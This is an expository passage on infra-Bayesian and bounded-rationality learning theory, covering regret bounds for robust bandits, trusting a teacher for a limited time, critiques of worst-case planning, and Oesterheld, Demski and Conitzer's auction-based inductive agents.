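### How quickly an agent can learn the right set

So far the set has been given, but an agent usually has to learn which of many sets contains the true process. Recent results on this mostly concern bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and observes the outcome. In Kosoy's version, each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions over outcomes to each option. An adversary picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the learner's choice, and can pick a different one each time.

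Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their average total number of trips is fixed, and the city can learn it. The split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and may never follow a pattern the city can learn. A hypothesis specifies the total and leaves the split to the adversary.

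The measure of success is regret. After T rounds it is

T × V − (the learner's expected total reward),

where V is the best worst-case reward per round that somebody who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. Kosoy proved that, for a class of problems with a linear structure, regret grows no faster than √T apart from logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors and the constants, the average loss per round is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

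This is less demanding than the usual comparison with the best fixed action in hindsight. A good reason to accept it comes from Appel and Kosoy (2025), who point in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* to a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of each task. They also extend the theory well beyond linear bandits. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below 1. For tasks made up of repeated episodes with a limited number of states, they improve an earlier regret bound from order T^(2/3) to order √T. Part of their algorithm imitates a prediction market, and no known version of it achieves this rate in polynomial time.

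Kosoy and Pathak (*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, 2026) give a polynomial-time learner with regret of about √T for a narrower class. The options and outcomes are points in a ball, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that limit the average outcome for each option. No learner can improve on √T here by more than logarithmic factors. They also show that several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient method for those would also solve many problems that most computer scientists think can't be solved efficiently.

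A simpler version of their algorithm starts with a narrow guess about which average outcomes the adversary can produce. It picks the option with the best worst case under this guess, repeats it for a block of rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside the guess, the algorithm widens the guess to include that average. It may never discover everything the adversary could do, but outcomes the adversary never uses don't harm it. The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and assumes the worst only within that hypothesis.

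In February 2023, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* called the general guarantees then available for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak". Later results are much stronger, but they apply only to bandits and to tasks that restart with each episode, so they don't cover agents whose mistakes have permanent consequences.

### Trusting a speaker for a limited time

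Demski argues that no computable listener can both be open to every pattern in a speaker's remarks and trust the speaker completely. One reply for mathematics, based on incomplete hypotheses and made in a comment on Demski's post, is that such trust covers an unlimited future, because it requires the listener to believe that anything the speaker will ever say is true.

Suppose a student learns from a teacher, who states questions with their answers, and takes tests from an examiner, who rewards correct answers to yes-or-no questions. Complete trust in the teacher means believing that every answer the teacher ever gives is correct. To apply this to a new question, the student would have to know whether the teacher will ever answer it. If the teacher is listing the theorems of PA, no program can determine this for every question.

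The student can instead adopt the hypothesis that if the examiner asks a question at step t and the teacher answers it by step t + 1,000, the teacher's answer is correct. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis with this content would also have to predict the examiner's questions, which may be far too hard, but an incomplete hypothesis can leave them unspecified. If the student can also simulate the teacher, and combines this hypothesis with one that predicts the teacher's answers, it will correctly answer every question the teacher has answered or will answer in the next 1,000 steps.

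This doesn't avoid the sorting argument, because the student is still a program and answers its own version of the sentence G incorrectly. An honest teacher can't state the truth about that sentence before the deadline, since the student would then answer correctly. The hypothesis therefore leaves G open, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis would have to give it a probability.

Another participant in the discussion found it philosophically unsatisfying that the student can't even conceive of an honest teacher, only of one who is reliable for the next 1,000 steps. The response was to change the example so that the teacher and the examiner both ask a question, let the student reply and then reveal the correct answer. Perfect honesty is now easy to act on, because the student only has to repeat the answers it has already heard. The student may also learn to simulate the teacher in real time, and so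 answer all the teacher's questions. But to combine these abilities to answer a question from the examiner, the student might have to search the teacher's entire future.

The student can therefore learn two hypotheses without learning everything that follows from the two together, which a logically omniscient Bayesian can't do. This seems to be an advantage for logical uncertainty, because the theory has to allow for reasoners who fail to see consequences.

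However, the reply is only a sketch and doesn't prove that a particular learner would acquire these hypotheses at a reasonable rate. The bandit theorems don't supply this proof, because they concern rewards and not sentences of arithmetic. The 2017 theorem comes closer. If the data record the truth values of a series of decidable sentences, "exactly one sentence in each group of three is true" is an incomplete hypothesis, and Kosoy's forecaster will learn it. But the forecaster must receive the truth values in order, while a logical inductor can learn the same pattern when the proofs arrive late. Logical induction also has theorems about undecidable sentences and about coherence with PA in the limit, and infra-Bayesianism has no established counterpart to these.

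### Is the worst case a sensible guide?

Planning for the worst looks like a bad policy in general. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but it would be silly to choose every action with that in mind. Defenders of the theory answer that an agent has a prior over many incomplete hypotheses, and one of them can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that limit from experience, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

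This answer depends on the agent having the right hypotheses. Suppose that every day an agent can spend $50 on a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red, and that it sees the ball whether or not it buys. The true chance of red is 0.9, but the agent's only hypothesis is that the chance lies between 0.4 and 1. In the worst case a ticket loses $10 on average, so the agent never buys, although each purchase would gain $40 on average. Its regret is still zero, because never buying is the best policy given only that hypothesis. If the agent's class also contained "the chance of red is at least 0.9", the same regret guarantee would require it to start buying. Appel and Kosoy point out that when several hypotheses are true, a successful learner does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees, or better.

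The choice of sets therefore matters at least as much as the choice of a prior does for a Bayesian. It also mixes ignorance with dislike of risk, which a Bayesian keeps separate. A wide set may reflect either one, and Kosoy describes the adversary in the rule as a mathematical representation of aversion to risks that can't be quantified. Two agents with the same evidence might use different sets for either reason, and it would be hard to tell which had made a mistake.

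The realizability assumption also remains. Kosoy and Pathak state that the class must contain a true hypothesis, although that hypothesis describes the environment only partly. Including the set of all distributions makes the assumption true automatically, but if that is the only true hypothesis, every bet on the data is valued at its worst possible outcome and the guarantee is empty. The agent needs a true hypothesis that is informative enough to act on.

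This is still a considerable improvement. The coin-watcher with hypotheses of 1/3 and 2/3 could have used the set of all probabilities between them, which includes the fair coin's 1/2, and nothing would have made its beliefs swing. A computable reasoner facing PA has no correct complete hypothesis, but it has many correct incomplete ones, such as "this program always outputs 0, 1 or 2". Players in a game can likewise learn some regularity in their opponents' behaviour without a full model of it. That would be useful because, according to Kosoy and Pathak, the grain of truth problem is still open despite progress with reflective oracles.

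### Testing hypotheses by the rewards they promise

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) requires even less of a hypothesis, which doesn't have to describe the world at all. In this theory, an agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each time chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis recommends an option and gives a figure for the reward, called its promise.

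A bounded rational inductive agent must satisfy two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must justify rejecting it by sometimes following its recommendations and receiving rewards that fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

For example, suppose that in each round the agent can either bet on a binary digit of π, where the bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise, or take a sure payment that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. The position of the digit doubles each round, so the digits soon become too remote to calculate. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. It never falls short, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually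 be at least as high as the sure payment in every round.

Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the agent earns about 0.5 on average when it tests this hypothesis, so it can't keep rejecting the hypothesis either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.4, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. To earn that much on average, the agent must bet on the digit almost every time the payment is 0.4 and take the payment almost every time it is 0.6.

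Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, and soon can't afford to win again. Small allowances let every hypothesis return for further tests, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. The agent takes slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, it can't run within the same time limit.

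The theory also covers decisions that depend on the agent itself. Suppose the agent can take either 50 cents or an envelope, which contains a dollar if the agent's program would choose the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent with a fixed program can't choose consistently, because whichever option it took, it would know that the other was worth more. A bounded rational inductive agent considers only rewards that it actually receives. The hypothesis "take the 50 cents, and expect 50 cents" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent learns to take the 50 cents almost every time.

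When two such agents play a game repeatedly, each eventually receives an average reward at least as high as it could guarantee with a fixed move. The theory allows almost any outcome that gives both players more than this minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, they may learn to cooperate even though each tries only to maximise its reward in the current round. This possibility is attractive to anyone who hopes that rational agents can cooperate, but the theory allows so many outcomes that it predicts very little about what the agents will do.

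One can turn an infra-Bayesian hypothesis into a promise of this kind by recommending its best action and promising that action's worst-case reward. The two theories therefore offer similar protection, and neither compares the agent with the best action in hindsight. Unlike infra-Bayesianism, the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues doesn't need any hypothesis to be a true description of the world, but its guarantees are weaker because they hold only in the limit, with no rate of learning. Its agents estimate rewards but don't assign probabilities to sentences, and the paper leaves open whether a stronger criterion could add the coherence that logical inductors have. The theory also doesn't give odds for betting on Goldbach's conjecture today, and Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory of this kind could.
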